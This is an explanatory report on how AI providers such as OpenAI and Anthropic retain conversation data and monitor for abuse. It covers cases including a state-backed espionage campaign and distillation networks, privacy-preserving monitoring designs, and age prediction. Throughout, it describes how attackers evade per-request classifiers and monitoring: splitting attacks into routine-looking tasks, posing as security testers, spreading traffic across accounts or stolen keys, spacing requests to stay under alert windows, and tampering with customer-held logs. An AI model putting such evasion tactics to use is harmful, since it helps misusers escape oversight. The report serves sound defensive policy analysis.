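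Best-of-N jailbreaking is a fairly weak reason to store conversations. A provider that deletes every prompt and keeps only a count of blocked requests can still notice when a classifier blocks 300 requests from one account in an afternoon.

Suppose a classifier flags only 10% of an attacker's requests, because most of them look routine, and 0.1% of everyone else's. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker and everyone sends equally many requests, only about 1% of the flagged requests come from attackers. But after 1,000 requests each, an attacker has about 100 flags and an ordinary user has about one. A provider that investigates every account with more than 20 flags would find nearly all the attackers and almost nobody else, and it would need to store only each account's flag count.

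In practice, false flags are concentrated on certain users. A professional security tester asks for many of the same things as a criminal hacker, so the classifier will flag the tester repeatedly. To tell the two apart, the provider has to read some of what they wrote or find out who they are. Counting flags per account also fails if the attacker spreads the 1,000 requests over 1,000 accounts, because hardly any account will then have more than one flag. The provider first has to discover that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

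### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and its operators pretended to be security professionals testing a client's defenses.

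Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" led it to detect the campaign. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

At its peak, the group sent several requests per second, which a provider could see from timestamps alone. But honest programmers also run automated agents this fast, so the timestamps would have justified a closer look but not a ban. Anthropic probably had to read the requests to tell an intrusion from a security test that a client had ordered. It also warned affected organizations, which would have been difficult without a record of whom the group had attacked.

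The checks Anthropic ran on single requests in 2025 did not stop the campaign, but newer ones might stop parts of it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block individual requests for prohibited activities such as mass data theft. The espionage group had Claude extract password hashes and create a hidden account for later access, and a good classifier might block both requests. It would then also block many security testers, unless Anthropic had approved them in advance.

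Guru and colleagues also analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used Claude to develop malware, which checks on individual requests have a fair chance of catching. The most dangerous users were harder to recognize. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 known attack techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk users each did. It differed from them by linking the techniques into a largely automatic operation, and a provider can see such a sequence only if it has kept records of the earlier steps.

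This is good evidence that a history helps, but it can't show how many attackers a provider would miss without one. The researchers chose accounts whose malicious activity Anthropic already knew in enough detail to classify, so anyone who left few traces was unlikely to be in the data.

### Thousands of accounts with one owner

The best evidence for comparing accounts comes from companies that secretly copied Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and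 mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic published a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Many honest users might send something similar. It became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, a pattern that no check on a single request could have found.

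Anthropic linked the accounts mostly through signals other than conversations. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic identified the companies responsible from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, tips from other firms that had seen the same behavior. But it did need the prompts, or at least some fingerprint of them, to recognize that so many were variations on one text. According to Just Security, OpenAI had similar trouble and told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

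Anthropic did not publish how long these campaigns lasted. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Alibaba later ran a much larger campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, about nine times the total the company had disclosed in February. A check on single requests would have been more useful here, because Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic now has classifiers to detect such attempts. Banning accounts was less effective, because when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

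Anthropic's figures on distillation show that it could link thousands of accounts whose users were hiding the connection. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its product, so the figures don't measure how much danger to the public the records prevented.

### Cases where one request was enough, or nearly enough

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how well it spreads and evades the immune system. The classifier also blocked all the related exchanges, so Anthropic could have prevented the model from helping in this case without storing anything.

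Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent their requests through a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid the content. But the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, where they referred to the scientists as customers. Anthropic banned all the accounts it linked to the platform. The operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through ZDR partners.

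The check on one request stopped the most worrying help and gave Anthropic its first lead, but Anthropic needed other records to find the platform. The case supports the companies' claim about retention better than most, though it also shows that keeping records doesn't make a ban last.

Checks on single requests can also limit the damage from people a provider has not yet noticed. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

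The classifiers did not stop a customer of another reseller, who used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application about orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The work was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The customer finished in about an hour, so a month of earlier conversations might have added little. Account records were more revealing, because they showed that someone had created the account with a random email address shortly before using it and had logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

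Anthropic concludes that it needs both retained data and information about users and their institutions to offer help with advanced biology safely. It recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider that deletes its records could not make such a search, but a provider that does search also looks into the work of several innocent scientists for every worrying project it finds.

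Providers sometimes overstate how innocent each request looks. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to help buy foreign goods, probably for Russian government and defense customers. It says the manager's requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings that explicitly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. A classifier run on just one of those briefings might have caught the scheme.

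A Chinese app studio left fewer clues in its chats. Over two weeks in April 2026, it had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. The studio committed fraud by advertising the service as fully human, which no single exchange revealed. Storing more of the chats would not have helped much. But the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, so a provider that connected the programming work with the chats would have had a much better chance of detecting the fraud.

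### Detecting abuse without reading messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so messaging companies have long relied on other information to deal with abuse. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed online services about these methods between April and June 2021. She calls a technique "content-oblivious" if the company can use it without being able to open users' messages and files at will. User reports count because the recipient chooses to show the message to the company. Metadata, such as an account's age or the number of messages it sends per minute, also counts.

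Pfefferkorn sent the survey to 58 people and analyzed answers from 13, who represented 11 organizations. Their services ranged from WhatsApp, with about two billion monthly users, to the link-sharing site Lobsters, with about 2,000. She asked respondents which technique they found most useful for detecting each of 12 types of abuse. The table shows how many chose each technique for nine of those types. The rows do not add up to 13 because some respondents did not know or did not answer.

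| Type of abuse | Automated content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Grooming and other child sexual exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and inauthentic behavior | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 3 | 5 |

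User reports ranked first for nine of the 12 types of abuse. Scanning was clearly preferred only for child sexual abuse imagery, where software can compare files with a database of known pictures. In *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand*, a later Stanford FSI summary for a general audience, Pfefferkorn infers that encryption hinders detection most for this type of abuse.

The ranking has several weaknesses. Each respondent counts equally, so Lobsters has as much weight as WhatsApp, and the three smallest services chose user reports for almost everything. Among the ten large services, metadata ranked first for bots, and scanning ranked first for phishing and malware. Pfefferkorn also recruited many participants through her own and her supervisor's contacts, did not define "most useful", and warns that her results do not apply to all online services.

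The preference for user reports mostly doesn't apply to AI. Someone who receives a threatening message can report it, but when someone asks a chatbot to write malware, the only other party is the model, and the user won't report the request. Victims rarely know which model the attacker used, if any. The nearest equivalent to a user report is a tip from another company or the police, like those that helped Anthropic trace the copying campaigns.

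The experience with metadata carries over to AI services much better, at least for fake accounts. All nine respondents whose services used metadata against abuse relied on IP addresses and how often an account acts. All nine used metadata to find spam and bots, but only a minority used it to find hate speech or self-harm. Similarly, in the AI cases, payments and timing exposed networks of accounts but could not reveal what a virologist was planning.

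An AI provider has an advantage over an encrypted messenger because it can scan a prompt even if it deletes the prompt a second later. Pfefferkorn's survey covers techniques that work without access to content, although nine of her 13 respondents also scanned content automatically. Many of the services also kept records about their users. Most of those that used metadata looked at an account's age and whether anyone had reported it. The survey supports the idea that a company can fight many kinds of abuse without reading users' messages, but gives no reason to think it could do so without keeping any records about them.

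### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account

On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president for global policy described what had happened (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The attacker then used a second account. OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

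Families of victims have sued the company. According to one complaint cited in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the system had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning". The complaint also alleges that the safety team urged management to notify the authorities, and that the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead (Michigan Public, 2026). A court would have to establish whether these allegations are true.

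According to OpenAI, it had enough data in June 2025 to detect the problem and have people review it. Keeping the data longer would not obviously have changed the decision not to refer the account to the police, which depended on the company's threshold for referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because people may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account.

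The second account is a different kind of failure. A ban stops someone from using one account, but the provider can then no longer see what that person does unless it recognizes them when they come back. OpenAI has not explained which signals it compares or why they failed. It found the second account once it had a name to look for, so it may already have held data that could connect the two.

If OpenAI automatically blocked every new user who shared a name with someone it had banned for violence, it would block many innocent people. A shared payment card or device is better evidence that a banned user has returned, although a determined person can change both.

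### What the police referral figures can and cannot show

OpenAI now contacts the police more often, or at least says more about it. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) covers the company's October 30 announcement, which said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. OpenAI did not give figures for earlier quarters, so outsiders cannot tell whether over 200 is an increase. It also did not say how many referrals led to arrests or how many concerned people who posed no danger.

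OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence, one of which was about a Brazilian farmer. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

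If the lawyer is right, investigators had only half the conversation, and the missing half might have helped either side. A threat can read very differently if the model had just proposed writing a crime novel, so half a conversation may be too little evidence for deciding whether to jail someone.

A referral to the police also requires more identifying data than a ban, because the police need to know who the user is. If the user is on another company's app, OpenAI may have to ask that company for the user's name.

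### Detection rates with and without records

Anthropic gives no figures, in its threat reports or elsewhere, for how much abuse it catches with 30 days of records and how much it would catch without them. OpenAI's announcement about referrals doesn't include this comparison either. Both companies describe abuse that they found, so readers can't tell how much they missed or how much more they would have missed with a shorter retention period.

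Without such figures, the published cases justify keeping some records, but not for any particular period, and they don't show that a provider must keep everyone's full conversations. A company might detect abuse nearly as well with each account's payment details, timestamps and number of flags, plus the conversations of accounts already under suspicion. In Europe, the missing figures could become a legal problem because a provider has to be able to show why it needs the data it holds.

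A provider could start by rerunning its detection software on old cases while hiding records older than, say, one day or one week. This test would take little work, but it would favor the provider's current retention period. The old cases include only abuse the provider has already detected, usually with all its records available, so its current system would appear to catch all of it.

It would be fairer to hire testers to run fake campaigns on the service without telling the people who look for abuse. If R(d) is the share of these campaigns that the provider finds when it keeps records for d days, the benefit of keeping them for 30 days instead of seven is

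R(30) − R(7)

Suppose the testers run 200 campaigns, and the provider finds 120 with no records, 188 with seven days of records and 190 with 30 days. Keeping records for a week helps the provider find 68 more campaigns, which is a strong reason to do it, but keeping them for another 23 days adds only two. If the provider instead found 130 campaigns with seven days of records and 190 with 30, the longer period would be much easier to defend. The provider could repeat the test after deleting conversations and keeping only account data, and it should publish how many innocent users it flagged each time.

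OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, that will cover how well its safeguards work. The report would be a good place for these numbers, but Rijo points out that the company has not committed to any particular metrics.

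## Can monitoring work on records the provider cannot read?

A provider can use software to look for patterns of misuse over time in customers' records without any of its staff seeing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced such systems in the late summer of 2026, after many businesses had refused to let Anthropic store their conversations. The software still has to read the text, and the provider may learn too little from the results to stop the right person.

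### Thirty-day logs and the customers who could avoid them

OpenAI may keep abuse monitoring logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Business customers can apply for one of two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their prompts and responses out of the logs but lets them use every feature, including those that save content to work. Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps content out of the logs, and it overrides the setting that lets developers save responses on OpenAI's servers. Certain features can still store a ZDR customer's data. For example, an uploaded file can stay with OpenAI until someone deletes it.

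Customers with either exemption are responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI had therefore already handed part of its safety work to these customers, who know their users better than OpenAI does.

### Anthropic's June rule

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its strongest models on June 9, 2026. The rule applies to what Anthropic calls covered models, which could do unusual harm if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it added in November. Customers can't avoid the rule by buying access through a cloud platform, although on Amazon's and Google's platforms the data stays with the cloud company. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

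Anthropic tried to make the rule acceptable by limiting who could see the data. By default, its staff may not read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

This wasn't enough for many regulated businesses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a company that began storing sensitive data with Anthropic would have had to notify its own customers and rework contracts. Many of these companies also have to follow rules that allow their own staff, but not an Anthropic reviewer, to read material such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports.

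Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps secret, also would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

Anthropic expected to lose customers over the rule. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it said it expected "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt the rule too. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR).

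### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that a provider needs to look across conversations. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or which security tools could detect it. A system administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they may suggest that someone is preparing an attack.

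OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP), which works as follows:

1. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safety systems check it on its own.
2. The prompt and response go into encrypted storage that the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
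4. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act.
5. The customer investigates using its own records and can choose to send some of them to OpenAI.

OpenAI also planned a version for customers who don't want to run the storage themselves, in which OpenAI would store the content and the customer would control the encryption keys. This appears to be what its documentation now calls Private Retention with PSP (formerly "Eyes Off"), under which OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. Keeping only a sample exposes less data but makes a slow attack harder to detect. If an attack takes 50 harmless-looking steps and the system samples a tenth of requests, it would keep about five of those steps.

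OpenAI's exception for human review required by law suggests that somebody can decrypt these logs if a court orders it. If only the customer has the keys, OpenAI would need the customer's help to decrypt them. OpenAI does not state in its documentation who holds the keys for Private Retention, and refers readers to its technical white paper for more.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

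Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in early September. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and sends any flags to the customer's staff. Customers can choose customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately or together.

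The software also looks for stolen credentials, which EFS should handle particularly well. A thief using a bank's API key may send requests that look ordinary individually but differ from the bank's usual traffic. If the software flags them, the bank has a strong reason to act because it is the victim, and it can cancel the key without asking Anthropic.

The length of the window is unclear. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the 30-day requirement remains, while The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic did not give a length, and that attackers could exploit a short window by spacing out their activity. Suppose the software raises an alert when the window contains 20 suspicious requests, and an attacker makes one every two days. A 30-day window would contain at most 15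 of these requests and never trigger the alert, but a 60-day window would contain 30.

| | Anthropic's standard retention | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | EFS with all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or a cloud platform | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer, under the August plan | The customer |
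| What the provider's staff learn from a flag | They can open the content | Category and severity | Category and severity | Nothing, as far as Anthropic has announced |
| Who investigates | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer | The customer |

In late November, OpenAI's documentation listed both forms of PSP for approved customers, while Anthropic was still introducing EFS in phases. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks companies to fill in a form so that Anthropic can confirm their eligibility. Both systems are for businesses and are not available to people with ordinary ChatGPT or Claude accounts, who also discuss their illnesses and legal problems.

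### Keeping the provider out of the data

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's systems may be able to read data that its employees cannot. Monitoring software has to decrypt a conversation before it can classify it. A provider that wrote the software and can change it could in principle make it copy everything out. Customers therefore need some way to check what the software does.

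Audit logs offer modest protection. When a customer supplies its own encryption key to Anthropic, the customer's cloud audit logs record each use of it. A bank could see that Anthropic's systems had used its key 10,000 times overnight and ask why. But the logs would not show what those systems did with the decrypted text, and the bank would learn of any problem only afterwards.

Confidential computing can prevent some problems by using a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer whose memory the hardware protects even from the operating system. An administrator with full control of the server cannot read that memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how the hardware can also produce a signed statement identifying the code running there. Checking this statement from another computer is called remote attestation.

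A bank could use remote attestation to control a monitoring program. It would keep the decryption key in a key management service and approve one version of the program. When the program starts, the hardware measures its code and signs the result. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved version. If they match, it releases the key into the sealed area, where the program decrypts the conversations and looks for misuse. Changing even one line of the program changes the measurement, so the key service does not release the key.

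Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. If the approved version sends every conversation to the provider, the hardware will still confirm that it is the approved version. The bank, or an auditor it trusts, has to inspect the code and make sure that the program can send out only a label. The bank also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, because anyone who stole the secret signing key could forge the attestation statements.

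Good classifiers are often AI models that run on specialized chips outside the main processor, so the protection has to cover those chips too. Some of these chips, such as Nvidia's H100, support this directly. In theory, homomorphic encryption would avoid decryption entirely, because it allows computation on encrypted data, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered it too immature to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

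Software updates create a conflict between safety and privacy. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June. In a sealed system, each new version has a new measurement, and a careful bank would want to inspect it before releasing the key. If the inspection takes two weeks, the bank runs an outdated classifier in the meantime. If the bank approves every update automatically, it has to trust the provider again. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates among the challenges of these designs, along with appeals and incidents.

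*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites two existing systems of this kind, Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which run AI features on the companies' servers without letting the companies see users' data. But neither OpenAI's announcement of PSP nor Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentioned confidential computing. Anthropic warned that customers would pay their cloud company for data leaving their storage. This suggests that Anthropic's software may analyze at least some records outside the customer's account, where the customer could not easily watch it.

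The technology is plausible. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia calls PSP's architecture entirely feasible and says verification is the hard part. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* came out. Until they do, customers mostly have to trust that nobody at the provider can read the records.

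### Who can stop one abusive user?

Under EFS, the customer can restrict a single user. Suppose a pharmaceutical company has 5,000 employees using Claude, and the software flags one of them for trying to make a toxin more dangerous. The company can look up the employee's name and job, read the conversations, and suspend that account without affecting the other 4,999 employees. Anthropic never learns who the employee is.

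OpenAI could also restrict one person under PSP, but only if it receives a code for the user along with the category and severity, such as the safety identifier it already accepts from ZDR customers. Without a code, OpenAI might know that someone at the pharmaceutical company is doing something dangerous with biology, but not which person to block. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether PSP alerts include one. Adding a code would reveal very little and prevent a lot of over-blocking.

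### What if the customer is the abuser?

Suppose the pharmaceutical company is a front for a weapons program. EFS would send the flag to the people it was about. They could ignore it, and they would learn which requests had triggered it. They control the storage, so they might delete or change records before the software compared them with later ones.

Anthropic should still be able to exclude the crudest front companies, because it checks customers' eligibility before they join. Its documentation says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers who temporarily have ZDR, and it would probably keep these safeguards for EFS. But the classifier results that Anthropic keeps under ZDR come from checks on single requests, which can miss misuse spread over many requests.

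PSP deals with this case better because OpenAI also learns of the flag. It can't read the evidence, but repeated high-severity alerts would give it a reason to demand an explanation, and to suspend the customer if none came. The provider should receive at least each flag's category and severity. Without them, a dishonest customer is left to investigate itself, and they reveal almost nothing about a bank's clients.

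A provider could also make tampering harder by keeping a hash of each record, made when the record is written. It could then detect a changed or missing record without having stored the text. It could also refuse to serve a customer whose storage stopped responding.

### Abuse spread over several customers

An attacker who has stolen API keys from five companies can split requests among those companies' accounts. Suppose the software raises an alert when one customer makes 20 suspicious requests in a month, and the attacker makes 60, with 12 through each company. If the software examines each company's records separately, it raises no alert, even though the total is three times the threshold.

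Both companies say they want to catch abuse spread across accounts. This is fairly easy when all the accounts belong to one customer. When they belong to different customers, with separate storage and keys, the software can compare them only if some information leaves each customer's storage.

If OpenAI received a label for each suspicious request, it could notice that five companies had started producing the same kind of label in the same week. But the cause might be five security teams testing their defenses after news of a new software flaw. Matching hashes of the prompts would be better evidence of a single attacker, but only if the attacker sent identical text everywhere, because changing one word would produce a different hash.

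Data outside the conversations may help more. To run its services, OpenAI collects "system data", which includes account data and usage statistics that contain no customer content. If the attacker uses all five stolen keys from one computer, the IP address could link the keys without anybody reading a prompt. Anthropic linked the fraudulent accounts of Chinese AI developers partly in this way. A more careful attacker would use a different address for each key, and the connection would then be much harder to find with private storage than with a single large log.

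### False alarms and appeals

Under PSP, OpenAI sees only the category and severity of a flagged conversation, so it can't read the conversation to check for a false alarm. It can act on the category and severity alone, which will hurt some innocent people, or wait for the customer to investigate, which gives a real attacker more time.

The customer's staff are often better reviewers than outsiders. A bank's security manager knows that the employee who keeps asking about password theft runs the bank's authorized break-in tests. An outsider reading the same conversations might conclude that the employee is a criminal. But customers also make mistakes. An Interactive Brokers employee, for example, dismissed a correct sanctions alert.

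Customers also have to pay staff to review the alerts. Help Net Security tells security managers at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank has a team that works around the clock, but a startup with ten employees may have nobody who can tell a dangerous biology question from a harmless one. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, so the system may suit large companies better than small ones.

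Under PSP, a customer can appeal by sending OpenAI the relevant conversations. Customers can choose whether to share them, but they may have to give up some privacy to correct OpenAI's mistake. OpenAI also can't be sure that it has received everything, since a guilty customer could leave out the worst prompts. Hashes would also help here by showing whether each conversation matched what the customer originally sent and whether any were missing.

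The end user is in the weakest position. If the company behind a tutoring app gets an alert about a student, she may never see it, and only the company can ask OpenAI to reconsider. If the company decides that one student isn't worth the trouble, she has nobody to appeal to. EFS doesn't protect her any better, because the company that receives the flag also decides whether to cut her off.

### When the provider can still read the content

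OpenAI's promise not to look has exceptions. Even under Private Retention with PSP, the company keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI can also impose what it calls Safety Retention on a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely dangerous activity. The customer then loses ZDR for certain models, and OpenAI's staff may read content that its classifiers flag as a likely violation. This is a sensible measure because other customers keep their privacy. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first. The warning can help an honest company find the abuser among its users, but it also gives a front company the chance to leave before retention starts.

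As a temporary exception to its retention requirement, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications until EFS is ready. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as Anthropic backing away from the requirement. The headline overstates the change, since 30-day retention remains the default and Anthropic's documentation offers the temporary option only for Fable.

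Still, the exception weakens Anthropic's argument. In August it called 30-day retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks, and a few weeks later it let some customers use the same class of model with no retention. Anthropic could reply that large companies using Claude internally are less dangerous than unknown developers, and that it may withdraw the option if someone misuses it. That is reasonable, but it supports retaining data according to risk rather than retaining everyone's.

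### The New York Times preservation order

Records that a company keeps for one purpose can become evidence in a dispute about something else. In 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said zero data retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because it never had their data.

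The order was unrelated to catching hackers, and the users were not involved in the dispute. A provider can keep a promise to delete its safety logs after 30 days only if no court orders it to retain them. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows it to keep data longer when the law requires. The risk of such orders is a strong reason to store as little as possible, especially since nobody can predict which lawsuits will come.

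Moving the records to the customer's cloud account gives less protection than never storing them, because a court could demand them from the customer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained whether someone suing the AI company could also obtain the records. In American civil cases, a party may have to produce documents it controls, even if it doesn't physically hold them. If a contract entitles Anthropic's software to read a bank's logs every day, a lawyer could at least argue that Anthropic has some control over them. The bank's encryption keys would be a good answer to that argument, provided Anthropic cannot use them for anything except monitoring.

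## How much data does it take to sort users by age or level of trust?

A provider needs only a yes-or-no answer to record whether someone is an adult, but to be confident that the answer is true, it may need a selfie, a passport or months of data on the person's behavior. Trust is harder to establish than age, because no document shows what someone intends to do with a model.

A provider can group users by asking them, inferring the answer from their behavior, receiving a signal from their device or app store, or checking a document. *AB 1856* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis written for California lawmakers, compares these methods for determining age. Asking for a birth date burdens almost nobody, but a child can easily lie. Documents are more reliable, but people might have to send them to dozens of companies, and many adolescents don't have any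 that qualify. Inference requires a lot of data and is least reliable near the ages that matter most. The committee preferred the device signal, which California had already adopted.

| Method | What the provider receives | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | A stated age or birth date | People lie |
| Inferring from behavior | Activity times, topics, account history | It misjudges people near the age limit |
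| Device or app store signal | An age bracket | Someone entered a false age, or several people share the device |
| Checking a document | A birth date, or only a yes or no if a vendor does the checking | Some people have no accepted document |

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the account's age, the times of day its user is usually active, changes in usage over time, and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT turns on a teen mode, which restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play. The estimate can change, so ChatGPT may move an adult into teen mode after months of ordinary use.

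When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, it applies the teen protections. This is a reasonable default because a misclassified adult loses some features but keeps the account. The default would be much harder to defend if the restriction were a ban.

Adults can get out of teen mode by verifying their age through Persona, an identity verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and it stops running age prediction on the account. Some people who care about privacy may prefer this one-time check to having software analyze their habits indefinitely.

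OpenAI could still collect less data about adults. For a 40-year-old, it would only need to know that the user is over 18. A date of birth is useful for a 16-year-old, because ChatGPT can lift the restrictions on her eighteenth birthday.

### How often does age prediction fail?

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. The Decoder, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would classify about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

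Age detection can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode, some of whom objected to giving up more privacy to get out. Nobody has published how often this happens. If ChatGPT had 900 million adult users and misclassified 5% of them, it would restrict 45 million adults along with the 88 million minors it caught, so about a third of the people in teen mode would be adults. OpenAI could avoid restricting many of these adults by requiring stronger evidence that a user is a minor, but it would also miss more minors.

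Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the system in September 2026 for its report *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers created several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and posed as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about things like puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never turned on teen mode or asked for proof of age.

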